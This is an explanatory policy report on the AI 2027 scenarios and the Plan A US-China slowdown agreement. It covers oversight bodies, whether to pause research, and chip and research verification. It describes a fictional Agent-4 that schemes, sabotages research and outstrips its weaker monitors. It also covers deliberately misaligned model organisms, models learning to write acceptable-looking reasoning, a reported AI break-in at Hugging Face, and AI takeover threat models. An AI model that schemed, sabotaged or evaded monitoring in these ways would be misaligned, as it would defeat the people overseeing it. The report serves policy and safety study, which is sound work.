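| Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | Law required it by April 2026 | None in its mandate | None of its own | None in its mandate |
| CAISI | Operating | None under its voluntary agreements | Technical staff | Voluntary, with at least five companies |

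IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. Funding would matter even if testing became a legal duty. OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that included evaluations by CAISI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected that CAISI could not block a release under this proposal, and that a company could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. Late evaluations would be more likely if CAISI were understaffed.

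### Judging the evidence independently

In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee gets its evidence about Agent-4 from people who work for OpenBrain. Worried researchers argue for stopping, while other researchers and executives say the evidence is inconclusive. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed. The officials have legal authority, but they can't check who is right.

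In the slowdown ending, the outside researchers increase the project's alignment expertise fivefold and bring a wider range of views, which helps expose Agent-4. This is only a story, but it shows why the authors care about outside experts and how late those experts could arrive. OpenBrain brings them in only after the leak.

Government experts could run their own tests, as Kokotajlo suggests, but they would still depend on the company for the right model and enough information about how it was trained. Outside auditors such as METR have the same problem, and a company can also redact their findings or withdraw their access. A legal right of access would make auditors more independent. The government could also station inspectors inside the companies, as it does at nuclear power plants, to watch the work directly instead of waiting for reports. Inspectors who spend years with the same colleagues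 might come to share their assumptions, so rotating them would help.

No legal right would give the government the knowledge it lacks. IFP thinks policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast how AI is changing AI research, and that they need more information than open letters and the companies' private studies provide. Most people with the necessary experience have worked at one of a few companies, so the government can't easily find experts with no ties to them.

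Oversight gets harder as AI does more of the research. By April 2028 in the slowdown ending, AI systems have written most of the safety case and the tests for the first superintelligence. The human researchers can't keep up, and they know they may have missed something. Government inspectors would need their own AI assistants, but OpenBrain controls America's frontier AI after the merger, so the assistants would probably come from the company being inspected. If there were several independent developers, inspectors could choose among their assistants, although models trained in similar ways might share the same flaws.

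Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that once governments adopt Plan A, it is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system they mistakenly think is safe. He worries most about the early years, before regulators have built up their skills. Even people who doubt that the United States and China will ever reach an agreement therefore have a good reason to support hiring and training regulators now.

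### Capture and abuse

Even a well-informed government overseer may side with a company if the government owns part of it. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* passed on reports that senior officials had discussed buying stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated voluntarily giving the government shares. Public ownership could spread the profits from AI more widely, but the government would lose money whenever its inspectors delayed a valuable model.

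The Pentagon has a different conflict of interest, because it wants to use the models it assesses. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who agrees has little reason to recommend a delay. CAISI does not buy weapons, but it belongs to an administration that prefers cooperation to regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the Vice President praised this approach in September while presenting another AI order and an agreement with the industry.

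Kokotajlo has become somewhat less worried about capture. He said in July that the administration's fights with Anthropic showed it was more willing to stand up to the leading company than he had expected when he wrote *AI 2027*. He added that this could be "for better or for worse". The government could use its power over a company to force it to be careful or to force it to serve the President.

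Some readers of Marsh's post on the AI Futures Project's blog feared the government more than the companies. One named several politicians and AI executives and strongly preferred to leave power with the executives. The same reader worried that regulation could stifle AI as it had nuclear power, and would accept only narrowly defined rules. IFP similarly warns against creating a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

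An appendix to *AI 2027* suggests some protections. AI advisers would follow public principles about what advice to give. Developers would share certain capabilities widely so that no faction had much better AI than everyone else. Many people, helped by their own AI systems, would monitor any use of the most dangerous capabilities. The Oversight Committee adopts a small version of this monitoring when it opens its logs to all its members. Giving a congressional committee access to the same logs would bring in people who don't command the AI, including members of the opposition. The law would have to guarantee this access, because a contractual arrangement lasts only as long as the company and the White House want it to.

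## Should the leading company race or slow down once AI automates its research?

Overseers can use logs and inspectors to see what a company's AI is doing, but someone still has to decide whether the company may keep using it. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee decides this in October 2027. The authors think OpenBrain should slow down, but they don't want anyone to copy the slowdown they wrote. Their reasons involve how short OpenBrain's lead is by then and what it would lose by delaying.

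### From the superhuman coder to the vote

OpenBrain automates its coding in March 2027, when Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder. Nobody at the company proposes stopping then. Human researchers still choose most of the experiments, and Agent-3 is not plotting against them. The vote on whether to slow down comes seven months later, after Agent-4 has overtaken humans at every part of AI research and shown signs of sabotage.

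Overall AI progress speeds up by less than the progress multiplier in *AI 2027*, which applies only to algorithms. Algorithms normally account for about half of all progress, and compute keeps growing at its usual pace, so a multiplier of *m* speeds up overall progress by a factor of roughly (*m* + 1)/2.

| Date in 2027 | Progress multiplier | Overall speed-up | Ordinary algorithmic progress made in one month |
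|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | 2.5 | 4 months |
| June | 10 | 5.5 | 10 months |
| August | 25 | 13 | About 2 years |
| September | 50 | 25.5 | About 4 years |

If each multiplier holds until the next one in the table, OpenBrain makes about nine years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress between the start of March and the end of September, with about 70% of it in August and September. The company therefore has several fairly calm months in which it could slow down, but very few months to do so once August begins.

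### The arguments before the committee

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress now happen in weeks and that the whole project depends on an AI they cannot trust. Red-teaming and probes of Agent-4's internal activity have both produced warning signs. The team has also built "model organisms", models it deliberately made misaligned to test its methods. OpenBrain could not reliably detect the misalignment in these models or train it away. The experiment shows that a scheming Agent-4 could have got through training, but it does not show that Agent-4 is scheming.

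Opponents of a slowdown reply that probes and red-teaming often give false alarms. They say that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside secure data centres. They also point out that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute.

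They are right that the evidence is circumstantial, but their confidence in the monitoring is hard to defend. Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors and runs the company's cybersecurity. According to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's scenario, if the company uses 1% of its compute for a monitor that takes a tenth as much compute to run as Agent-4, the monitor can check only a tenth of Agent-4's computation.

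Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings, so comparing them shows what racing and slowing down might lead to if the warnings are correct. AI 2027 does not include a third ending in which the alarm is false and OpenBrain gives up its lead for nothing, a possibility the committee also has to consider.

### What a two-month lead is worth

At a multiplier of 50, two months of research produce 100 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or more than eight years. OpenBrain's actual lead in October is smaller because its multiplier was only 25 in August. August and September together give 75 months, or a little over six years.

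DeepCent's multiplier in August is only 10. If it stayed there, DeepCent would need seven and a half months to make up those 75 months, and OpenBrain could pause for fairly long without losing its lead. But DeepCent's AI systems also improve, and in the slowdown ending its multiplier is 150 by February 2028. If DeepCent accelerates much as OpenBrain did, but two months later, "two months behind" is a better measure of the gap.

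Diminishing returns could also shrink the lead. If human researchers would take five to ten years to exhaust a line of research, AI systems with a multiplier of 50 would take about five to ten weeks. OpenBrain could then be waiting for a new approach while DeepCent caught up with the old one. In the race ending, Agent-4 finds the new approach in November and uses it to build Agent-5, which puts DeepCent three months behind.

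### What the delay costs

When OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and switches to Safer-1, its algorithmic progress slows from 70 times the ordinary rate to 20 times. The overall speed-up falls from about 35 to about 10. OpenBrain also starts from a weaker model, and Safer-2 doesn't match Agent-4's October capabilities until January 2028. This three-month delay is longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead, and by December the two sides' systems are about equally capable.

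The President merges the American companies to win back the lead. The merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has 10%, so OpenBrain goes from having twice its rival's compute to having five times as much. In earlier years, brilliant researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, as they did at the Chinese company DeepSeek. By late 2027, AI systems do the research on both sides, so compute for running them and their experiments matters more.

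Still, extra compute rebuilds a lead slowly. In February 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150, so five times the compute makes OpenBrain only a third faster. At that ratio, OpenBrain gains about ten days on DeepCent every month. Starting level in December, it would need six months to rebuild a two-month lead, but superintelligence arrives after four.

Sabotage could work much faster. By February, American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%. If DeepCent's multiplier of 150 does not already include this, its effective multiplier is 90, and OpenBrain could regain two months of lead in less than two months. AI 2027 probably assumes the slower recovery, since DeepCent is still "hot on their tails" in April, when some of OpenBrain's researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4 and don't get it.

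The merger and the cyberattacks also have drawbacks that these numbers don't measure. A small committee ends up controlling America's frontier AI, and China considers going to war.

### The authors' four plans

The authors' labels for strategies, Plans A to D, help explain what they dislike about this slowdown. Marsh set out the labels in his guest post. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how much time each plan would allow for safety work. Greenblatt later co-wrote "AI 2040: Plan A".

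| Plan | Who slows down, and how | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under an agreement that each can verify | 10 years |
| B | The US government, which builds a lead of at least a year over China and spends it on alignment research | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | Nobody; the companies race while a few employees work on the risks | Whatever a small team can do with limited compute |

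The slowdown ending starts as Plan C with a lead at the very bottom of Greenblatt's range. It then becomes a poor version of Plan B. The government helps OpenBrain and attacks its rival, but never has the year's lead that Plan B requires. The race ending is closest to Plan D, although the government is more involved than Marsh's definition suggests.

Marsh thinks good outcomes are far more likely under Plan A than under Plan B, and more likely under B than under C or D. He writes that existential risks are "at least half as likely" under A as under B. The context makes clear that he meant *at most* half as likely, since the literal wording sets only a minimum for the risk under A. If Plan B carried a 40% risk of AI or human takeover, for example, Plan A would carry 20% or less.

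His main reason is that a government racing China has no good way to stop. It could use its AI to impose its will on the rest of the world, or hand over control to AI systems that may be misaligned. China might see either coming and start a war. The two countries could still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of hostile chip production. Plan B also makes it easier for leaders to keep their models secret and gather power, because they can say that winning requires it.

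Greenblatt added a Plan E, in which almost nobody works on the problem. He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, useful mainly for showing how much he thinks the choice of plan matters.

Greenblatt and Marsh reached different conclusions about where to put effort. Marsh, who thinks Plans C and D are the most likely and A the least, mainly wants to raise the chances of A and B. Greenblatt's 2025 analysis favoured concentrating on C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies can make a difference. Both positions make sense, since the best plan may not be the one that an extra year of work would help most.

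Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the team wrote the slowdown ending by assuming things turned out acceptably and looking for the smallest change to the story that might plausibly lead there. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project says this ending was harder to write than the first because the team was aiming for a good outcome from a difficult starting point. A story written this way can show that a good outcome is possible, but it gives no reason to think one is likely.

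According to Kokotajlo, most staff at AI companies expect to solve alignment as they go and see no need to slow down. A significant minority, he says, think alignment will be difficult and want their company to win the race so it can use its lead to work on safety. He disagrees with this minority and would prefer domestic regulation and international agreements.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

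*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues against the most common objection to slowing down, that the United States must race because it could not make sure China slowed down too. The scenario offers this objection some support. OpenBrain loses its lead within two months, at a time when officials on both sides think a small gap in AI could decide a war.

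The scenario also suggests a stronger version of the objection. DeepCent knows its AI may be misaligned but carries on because it can't risk falling further behind. If OpenBrain had stopped for a year, DeepCent's AI might have taken over. Slowing down can make a company's own AI safer, but not its rival's. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 gets good terms from DeepCent's misaligned AI because Safer-4 and the Americans are stronger.

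The usual reply to the case for racing is that America gains nothing from being ahead with an AI it doesn't control. In AI 2027's race ending, the United States wins by any ordinary measure, but almost everyone dies. China becomes desperate for a mutual pause in that ending after falling three months behind, and the President could have used the lead to get one.

The strength of the reply depends on more than the evidence about Agent-4. Let *p* be the chance that continuing to use Agent-4 leads to an AI takeover, and *r* the fraction of that risk that slowing down would remove. Let *q* be the extra chance that the delay leads to Chinese dominance, and suppose a takeover would be *k* times as bad as Chinese dominance. Slowing down is better if *p* × *r* × *k* is greater than *q*.

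Suppose an AI takeover would be five times as bad as Chinese dominance, slowing down would halve the risk of takeover, and the delay would add 30 percentage points to the chance of Chinese dominance. The committee should then slow down if it thinks the chance of takeover is above 12%. A member who thinks a takeover would be only twice as bad, that slowing down would remove a fifth of the risk, and that the delay would add 60 points would not slow down even if takeover were certain. Better evidence about Agent-4 would therefore be irrelevant to this member's decision, though it would settle the matter for some others.

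The stronger version of the objection lowers *r*, because a slowdown removes less of the total risk if DeepCent is likely to build a misaligned superintelligence anyway. An agreement that also slows DeepCent would raise *r* and lower *q*. This is why the authors consider an agreement so important, and why Kokotajlo wants more money for technology that can verify what chips are doing.

### How much luck does the good ending need?

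Kokotajlo himself says the slowdown ending depicts humanity "getting quite lucky". Quite a few things have to go right:

- Agent-4 gives itself away, though the authors think it "very plausible" that such scheming would go unnoticed.
- When researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, the copies fail to keep their stories straight.
- OpenBrain uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, because humans alone would be too slow, and Agent-4 does not manage to sabotage it.
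- Researchers find a training method that produces an aligned model within about two months.
- The heads of five rival companies accept a merger and don't go to court.
- China considers war but does not attack.
- Nobody on the committee seizes control of the AI systems.

If these seven things were independent and each had an 80% chance, all of them would happen about 21% of the time. The real chances are unknown, and 80% seems too high for some of them.

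The fourth item is the most important technically. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so researchers can read its plans. They train many models, check where each one's reasoning departs from the spec, and change the training until they get Safer-2, which is both transparent and aligned. This works only if the written reasoning continues to reflect what drives the model's behaviour. If researchers keep choosing the models whose reasoning looks best, they may end up with one that has learned to write acceptable thoughts. AI 2027 recognizes this danger, and OpenBrain avoids training the reasoning to look nice, but choosing among models by reading their thoughts creates some of the same pressure.

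The long list is a good argument against planning to follow the slowdown ending step by step, but a weaker one for racing. A slowdown could also succeed in ways that AI 2027 does not describe, perhaps because China agreed to talks in December 2027. If Agent-4 is misaligned, racing also depends on luck, because OpenBrain's quick fixes would have to work by accident in a company that had already stopped looking for the problem. Slowing down at least gives people more chances to notice a mistake.

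### Does talk of a race make things worse?

Another criticism is that AI 2027 may encourage a contest between America and China by presenting the choice as one. Officials who believe a race is inevitable have a reason to keep research secret, merge companies and refuse offers of a pause. In the scenario's race ending, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" A less confident President might have accepted China's concessions.

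Marsh sees a similar problem with policies that improve America's ability to race. Such policies make having no deal worse for China, which gives it a reason to negotiate. But they also make racing more attractive to the United States and increase each side's fear of the other. His team is generally worried about these policies, and its members disagree about export controls on chips.

So far, China has raced less than AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI companies into a single effort in mid-2026. When the authors checked their predictions that summer, they concluded that this had probably not happened. If American officials plan for a Chinese crash programme that does not exist, they could help cause one.

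The closest competition may be inside the United States. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In the scenario, two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only one month. That is half the minimum lead that Greenblatt gave for Plan C, so the leading company could use the whole month for safety work and achieve very little. Fortune (2026) reported that experts think no company can credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk losing ground to less careful rivals.

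In the authors' defence, the mistrust also appeared in their tabletop exercises. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in probably most of them, the players strongly wanted some kind of deal but were stopped by the fear that the other side would cheat in a hidden data centre. The exercises are modest evidence, because the players were not real heads of government and the organisers chose the setting. They do suggest that replacing the word "race" with a friendlier one would leave the main obstacle in place.

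### Slowing down before the crisis

Other critics think October 2027 is much too late to start slowing down, and the scenario itself supports their view. In March, OpenBrain lets its models think in long strings of numbers that people cannot read, because this makes them more capable. The main technical step in the slowdown ending is to return to readable English. If OpenBrain had accepted a less capable Agent-3 in the spring, it might never have needed Safer-1. AI 2027 says the story becomes more optimistic if AI systems are still reasoning mostly in honest English when they automate AI research.

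A pause in the spring would also have sacrificed less progress. One month at a multiplier of 4 brings four months of ordinary algorithmic progress, compared with more than four years at a multiplier of 50. DeepCent would gain a month either way, but that month would make a much smaller difference in capability in the spring. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, and Agent-3 tells people what they want to hear but does not scheme. Both would be safer assistants for alignment research than Agent-4.

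Nobody has much reason to stop in the spring, when no memo has leaked, the public isn't angry, and China has just stolen Agent-2. A safety team that asked for a pause would have only a general argument about where the research was heading. Some problems may also appear only in more capable models, so a company that stopped too early could use up its lead studying the wrong problems.

Choussat and Khoja write that in July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The call came after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Fortune reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to everyone at once, with some way to verify that a slowdown is happening.

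Asking for the tools is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to slow down. IFP adds that AI could still improve much faster than it does today under "paced" automation of AI research, and that pacing need not slow innovation overall. Companies could put some of the extra research capacity into making models safer or society more resilient, while the rest of the economy caught up with existing models.

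### How much does AI speed up research today?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that companies would still lose relatively little progress by slowing down. METR's October figures for Anthropic measure how fast its models improve overall, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. If algorithms account for half of progress, as in the scenario, these figures convert to a progress multiplier of roughly 1.6 to 2.6. At 2.6, a company that paused for one month would lose less than three months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

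Employees' own estimates are higher. In Anthropic's internal surveys, the average estimate of how much AI speeds up coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. These estimates are poor measures of the progress multiplier, because coding is only part of research and people judge their own speed badly. In the scenario, even a superhuman coder raises the multiplier only to 4. Kokotajlo cited an earlier METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI assistance while believing it made them faster. He also pointed out that the experiment's conditions were unfavorable to AI, since the programmers knew their large codebases well and mostly had little practice with AI tools.

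A later METR study found that AI sped programmers up by between 4% and 20%. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. By the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled the speed of coding at the leading companies. Greenblatt privately estimated that AI made the labour of AI research as a whole 1.7 times as fast.

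The team had been more cautious a few months earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its December update, assumed smaller AI speedups to research than the model behind *AI 2027* had for the period before coding is fully automated. This was a large part of why it predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old model.

A low multiplier today doesn't guarantee a long warning. In the scenario, the multiplier rises from 4 to 50 between March and September 2027. If a government waited until the speed-up was unmistakable and then needed six months to act, it could miss the whole period when pausing would require little sacrifice.

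### What would research have to settle?

OpenBrain's committee argues about whether the warnings are strong enough because nobody decided beforehand which evidence should trigger a slowdown. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog have proposed a procedure for milder cases. A company would audit a model several times during training, using many methods. If it found signs of misalignment, it would look for the cause, rewind the last stage of training as far as necessary and try again. If the attempts kept failing in consistent ways, it would change its plans and explain publicly why the problem seemed hard to solve.

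A company could keep training models until one fools the audit. Suppose the audit catches 90% of misaligned models and passes every aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, a model that passes has a 9% chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, the chance is 66% with the same audit. A string of failures is therefore a reason to trust the next pass less. A useful rule would limit the number of attempts and require the whole project to slow down after the last one. Researchers would first have to measure how often their audits miss misaligned models. They can only do this with models they have made misaligned themselves, which may be easier to catch.

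Greenblatt's estimates of the lead that alignment work needs run from two months under Plan C to ten years under Plan A, so the answer is very uncertain. In the slowdown ending, the researchers go from Safer-1 to an aligned model in about two months. At a multiplier of 20, that is equivalent to a little over three years of ordinary research. But this assumes that AI speeds up alignment research as much as capabilities research. Researchers can usually test whether a new algorithm is better, but it is much harder to tell whether a model is honest, so alignment could fall behind however many AI researchers work on it. Governments would learn more about the lead they need from a direct comparison of the two speed-ups inside today's companies than from another overall productivity figure.

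Introducing an interview with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, Wiblin said that every major AI company has the same safety plan, which is to use AI itself to work out how to make it safe once it becomes very powerful and dangerous. He admitted that this sounds circular. OpenBrain tries this plan in both endings. In the race ending, about ten human alignment researchers depend on copies of Agent-3, which cannot distinguish good solutions from ones that only look good.

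The plan is more reasonable if people can check a proposed solution more easily than they can find one. Companies could test this now by giving research teams AI-written alignment work with deliberately hidden serious flaws, and measuring how many the teams find with and without help from weaker models. If the teams miss many flaws, a longer pause would be of limited use unless it also gave people time to get better at checking.

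## What agreement with China do the authors now propose?

The authors want the United States and China to delay superintelligence together, from 2030 to 2040, because a company or country that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. Under Plan A, the two governments would inspect each other's data centres so that neither had to rely on the other's word.

Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours four principles behind the plan:

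- Buy time. The two governments forbid an intelligence explosion, and AI research continues at something closer to its usual pace.
- Publish the research. Frontier AI companies reveal how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres.
- Spread AI widely. Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so no single project gets an overwhelming lead.
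- Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, both sides lose the computing power they have added since it began.

The agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies while the others checked what those companies were doing.

### The decade of delay

Under the deal, as the blogger hardlyworking1 describes it in *Executive summary*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world stops training new models. Training resumes under joint rules after a long negotiation.

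| Period | What happens in the Plan A scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Large-scale AI research stops for about six months |
| January 2030 | Companies begin training larger models again |
| Early 2030s | The two governments gradually raise a shared ceiling on what AI systems may be able to do |
| Mid-2030s | Progress pauses at about the level of the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
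| 2040 | Governments give aligned AI systems some powers of their own, and superintelligence follows |

What the authors call a slowdown would not feel like one to most people, because the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments later use tradable limits on compute to keep the economy from more than doubling in any year. People who lose their jobs live on a "citizens' dividend". Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices.

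During the pause in the mid-2030s, companies don't yet assume that their expert-level AI systems are aligned. They keep the systems in guarded data centres, have AI systems from other companies and countries watch them, and pay people to look for ways the systems could escape. The systems then work on alignment, at first under close supervision. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed might do it in a few years. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every calendar year, so the difficulty would be knowing whether to believe their results.

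If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue. If it were solved by then, governments would give AI systems the final say over a few matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders would still decide policy, but an AI could refuse to take part in a coup. This handover is the hardest part of the plan to reverse, because people who later discovered that the AI was misaligned would have to take control of the weapons back from it.

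Alexander argues against waiting much longer than a decade, partly because arms agreements tend to break down. Russia suspended its participation in its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by his count. He also warns that someone may be training AI on hidden chips, and that a dangerous model will need less and less hardware as chips and algorithms improve. Waiting also leaves the world exposed to other disasters that aligned AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

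### How would each side check the other?

Inspectors would focus on chips because they are easier to find and count than ideas. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that there are technically workable ways to measure compute and that only a few companies have enough of it to train frontier models.

Marsh proposed two of the plan's main tools in his 2025 guest post. One was a chip registry, a database that records who owns powerful AI chips and where they are. The US government could start building it without China's help. Intelligence agencies should be able to find most large data centres from the heat they give off. The Defense Production Act probably lets officials demand records from American companies. The government could later compare its registry with a Chinese one.

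Marsh's other tool was an "inference-only" retrofit, a package of equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Without it, the only way to be sure a data centre wasn't training anything would be to unplug it. AI companies would fight a deal that required unplugging their chips, because they earn most of their money by running models for customers. Marsh wanted the government to pay for working designs, try them in small American data centres, and train a few thousand installers and auditors.

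Plan A turns these ideas into a sequence:

1. The two governments take control of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can make sure that every new chip goes to a licensed customer.
2. Officials trace the existing chips, using sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres. The authors expect to find 98.5% of them.
3. Owners move nearly all of these chips to licensed data centres, which inspectors from the other country may visit.
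4. Most data centres run approved models for customers and do nothing else. Training and experiments take place in separate research data centres under much closer watch.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none left the building. Chips could also report their own location electronically, but that requires suitable hardware.

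*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors might find out what a data centre's chips are calculating, which cameras can't show. Devices called network taps copy the data passing between chips. The data centre promptly commits to a record of its work by producing a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. Inspectors choose some records at random and repeat the calculations on machines with no connection to outside networks. If the results don't match, the data centre has lied about what it was running.

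Random checks easily catch a large violation. If a forbidden training run accounts for 1% of a data centre's records, inspectors who check 500 records at random have a 99.3% chance of picking at least one from that run. They still have to recognise it as forbidden, and the check won't work if the taps have missed all the forbidden work. Researchers therefore propose combining several methods, including power measurements, interviews with staff, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary spying.

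Kokotajlo estimates that the hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. That is little compared with what companies spend on AI, so secrecy and trust are likely to be bigger problems than cost.

Marsh warned that verification gets harder with every year of delay. As China builds its own chip industry, foreign sales records will be less useful for locating its chips. The total number of chips is also growing, so missing the same share would leave more of them hidden. If inspectors missed 1% of a stock of 200 million chips, 2 million would be hidden, and twice as many if the stock doubled. He suggested a modest first agreement that would only let the two countries inspect each other's large data centres. It would limit neither side's research but would give them a system to build on.

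### Total research transparency

Counting chips tells the governments where AI research happens. They also have to decide which research is too dangerous, and for that the authors want almost everyone to be able to see it. Under "total research transparency", each research data centre would sort its information into three databases:

- An opaque internal database would hold model weights, some training data and other sensitive material. No human could look inside it directly, including the company's own researchers.
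- A transparent internal database would hold nearly everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Only people inside the secure site could read it directly.
- A transparent public database would record everything that entered or left the site. Anyone could read it.

Outsiders could ask for material from the internal transparent database, or have an AI search it and write them a report. Whatever they received would also go into the public database. They could also buy compute inside the research data centre and use it much as a company researcher does, for example to run experiments on a half-trained model. The AI companies would still own the data centres, but American and Chinese monitors would make sure the logs were complete.

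To stop thieves from smuggling out the weights, the data centre would send out no more than about one megabyte per second, or 86 gigabytes a day. That is enough for a great deal of code and text but not for large training datasets. This capacity would be auctioned.

At one megabyte per second, a hypothetical 10-terabyte weights file would take about 116 days to send out. Alexander wrote that stealing weights over the network would take decades. For a file of this size, that would be true only if a thief had to hide the theft in a small part of the outgoing traffic, about 1.6% of the capacity for a theft lasting 20 years. Outsiders could examine all the traffic, so a thief might be limited this much, but the speed cap alone doesn't guarantee it.

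The weights also have to be sent to the data centres that serve customers, over a much faster channel, and both ends have to be secure. Even without stealing the weights, someone could train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation.

The authors would accept these risks because they are more afraid of bad regulation than of secret projects. If research is public, officials can hear from academics and rival companies instead of having to rely only on experts from the companies they regulate.

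Openness should also give companies less reason to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text, but each company is tempted to try unreadable reasoning in case it works better and a rival gets there first. Under Plan A, a company that switched would have to share the result with its competitors, so it would gain little in return for making its own models harder to monitor.

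Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supports this part of the plan because she knows how hard it is to audit a secretive company. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, she describes METR's study of four AI companies in early 2026. Her team had to explain in advance how each question related to misalignment, and couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Lawyers and press staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them.

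Cotra argues that under total transparency, outsiders could look around before deciding what mattered, and could easily check whether a company was following a rule. Auditing is her job, so she has a professional interest in access, but total transparency would make much of that job unnecessary.

The authors compared their favourite option with three others. Their percentages for how much algorithmic progress would leak are very rough guesses, which they invite security experts to improve.

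| Option | Who can see the research | Can companies train new models? | Algorithms leaked | Can the public judge safety cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | Yes | 67% | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; others get edited reports | Yes | 47% | Depends on the editing |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages out | Yes | 14% | No |
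| Shut it all down | No large-scale research to see | No | Not applicable | No new safety cases to judge |

If these guesses are about right, editing the reports does little to keep algorithms secret, because researchers remember what they learned and take it home. To reduce the leak to 14%, governments would have to confine the researchers. The choice between total and filtered transparency therefore depends on whether outside scrutiny is worth leaking another 20 percentage points of the algorithms.

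### Can regulators slow down ideas?

Plan A allows compute to grow while slowing algorithmic progress. The authors chose this combination because a hidden project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. They want companies to improve their models mainly by using more chips, and to prefer algorithms that only work at a large scale.

Some readers doubt that publication would stop companies from looking for better algorithms, because a company might still profit by being first and researchers like to get credit for discoveries. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement says that Romeo Dean, one of Plan A's authors, accepted much of this argument on a podcast and said that regulation would have to be the main way to slow algorithmic progress, since openness might not be enough.

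Another commenter on the announcement imagined how that regulation might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model seem a little smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, who are also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that the technique may encourage scheming, but the companies are already using it on a large scale. The commenter guessed that regulators could at most halve the speed of algorithmic progress, and had far more trust in governments' ability to control factories and chips.

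The story is invented, but it identifies a weakness that counting chips would not fix. Inspectors who agree on the number of chips in a building may still disagree for months about whether a new training method is dangerous. *Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay critical of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that the plan "contains only half of a deal" because it explains in detail how each side would see the other's research but not how the two governments would decide what to forbid. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* similarly concludes that the weakest part is the conduct of the people in charge, not the technology.

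The authors would reply that the details have to come later because nobody knows yet which methods will be dangerous. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) excerpted, Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two countries spied on each other, but their staffs were in constant contact about the war. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together in the same way. But the wartime allies had a common enemy they could see, while these officials would often disagree about whether there was any danger.

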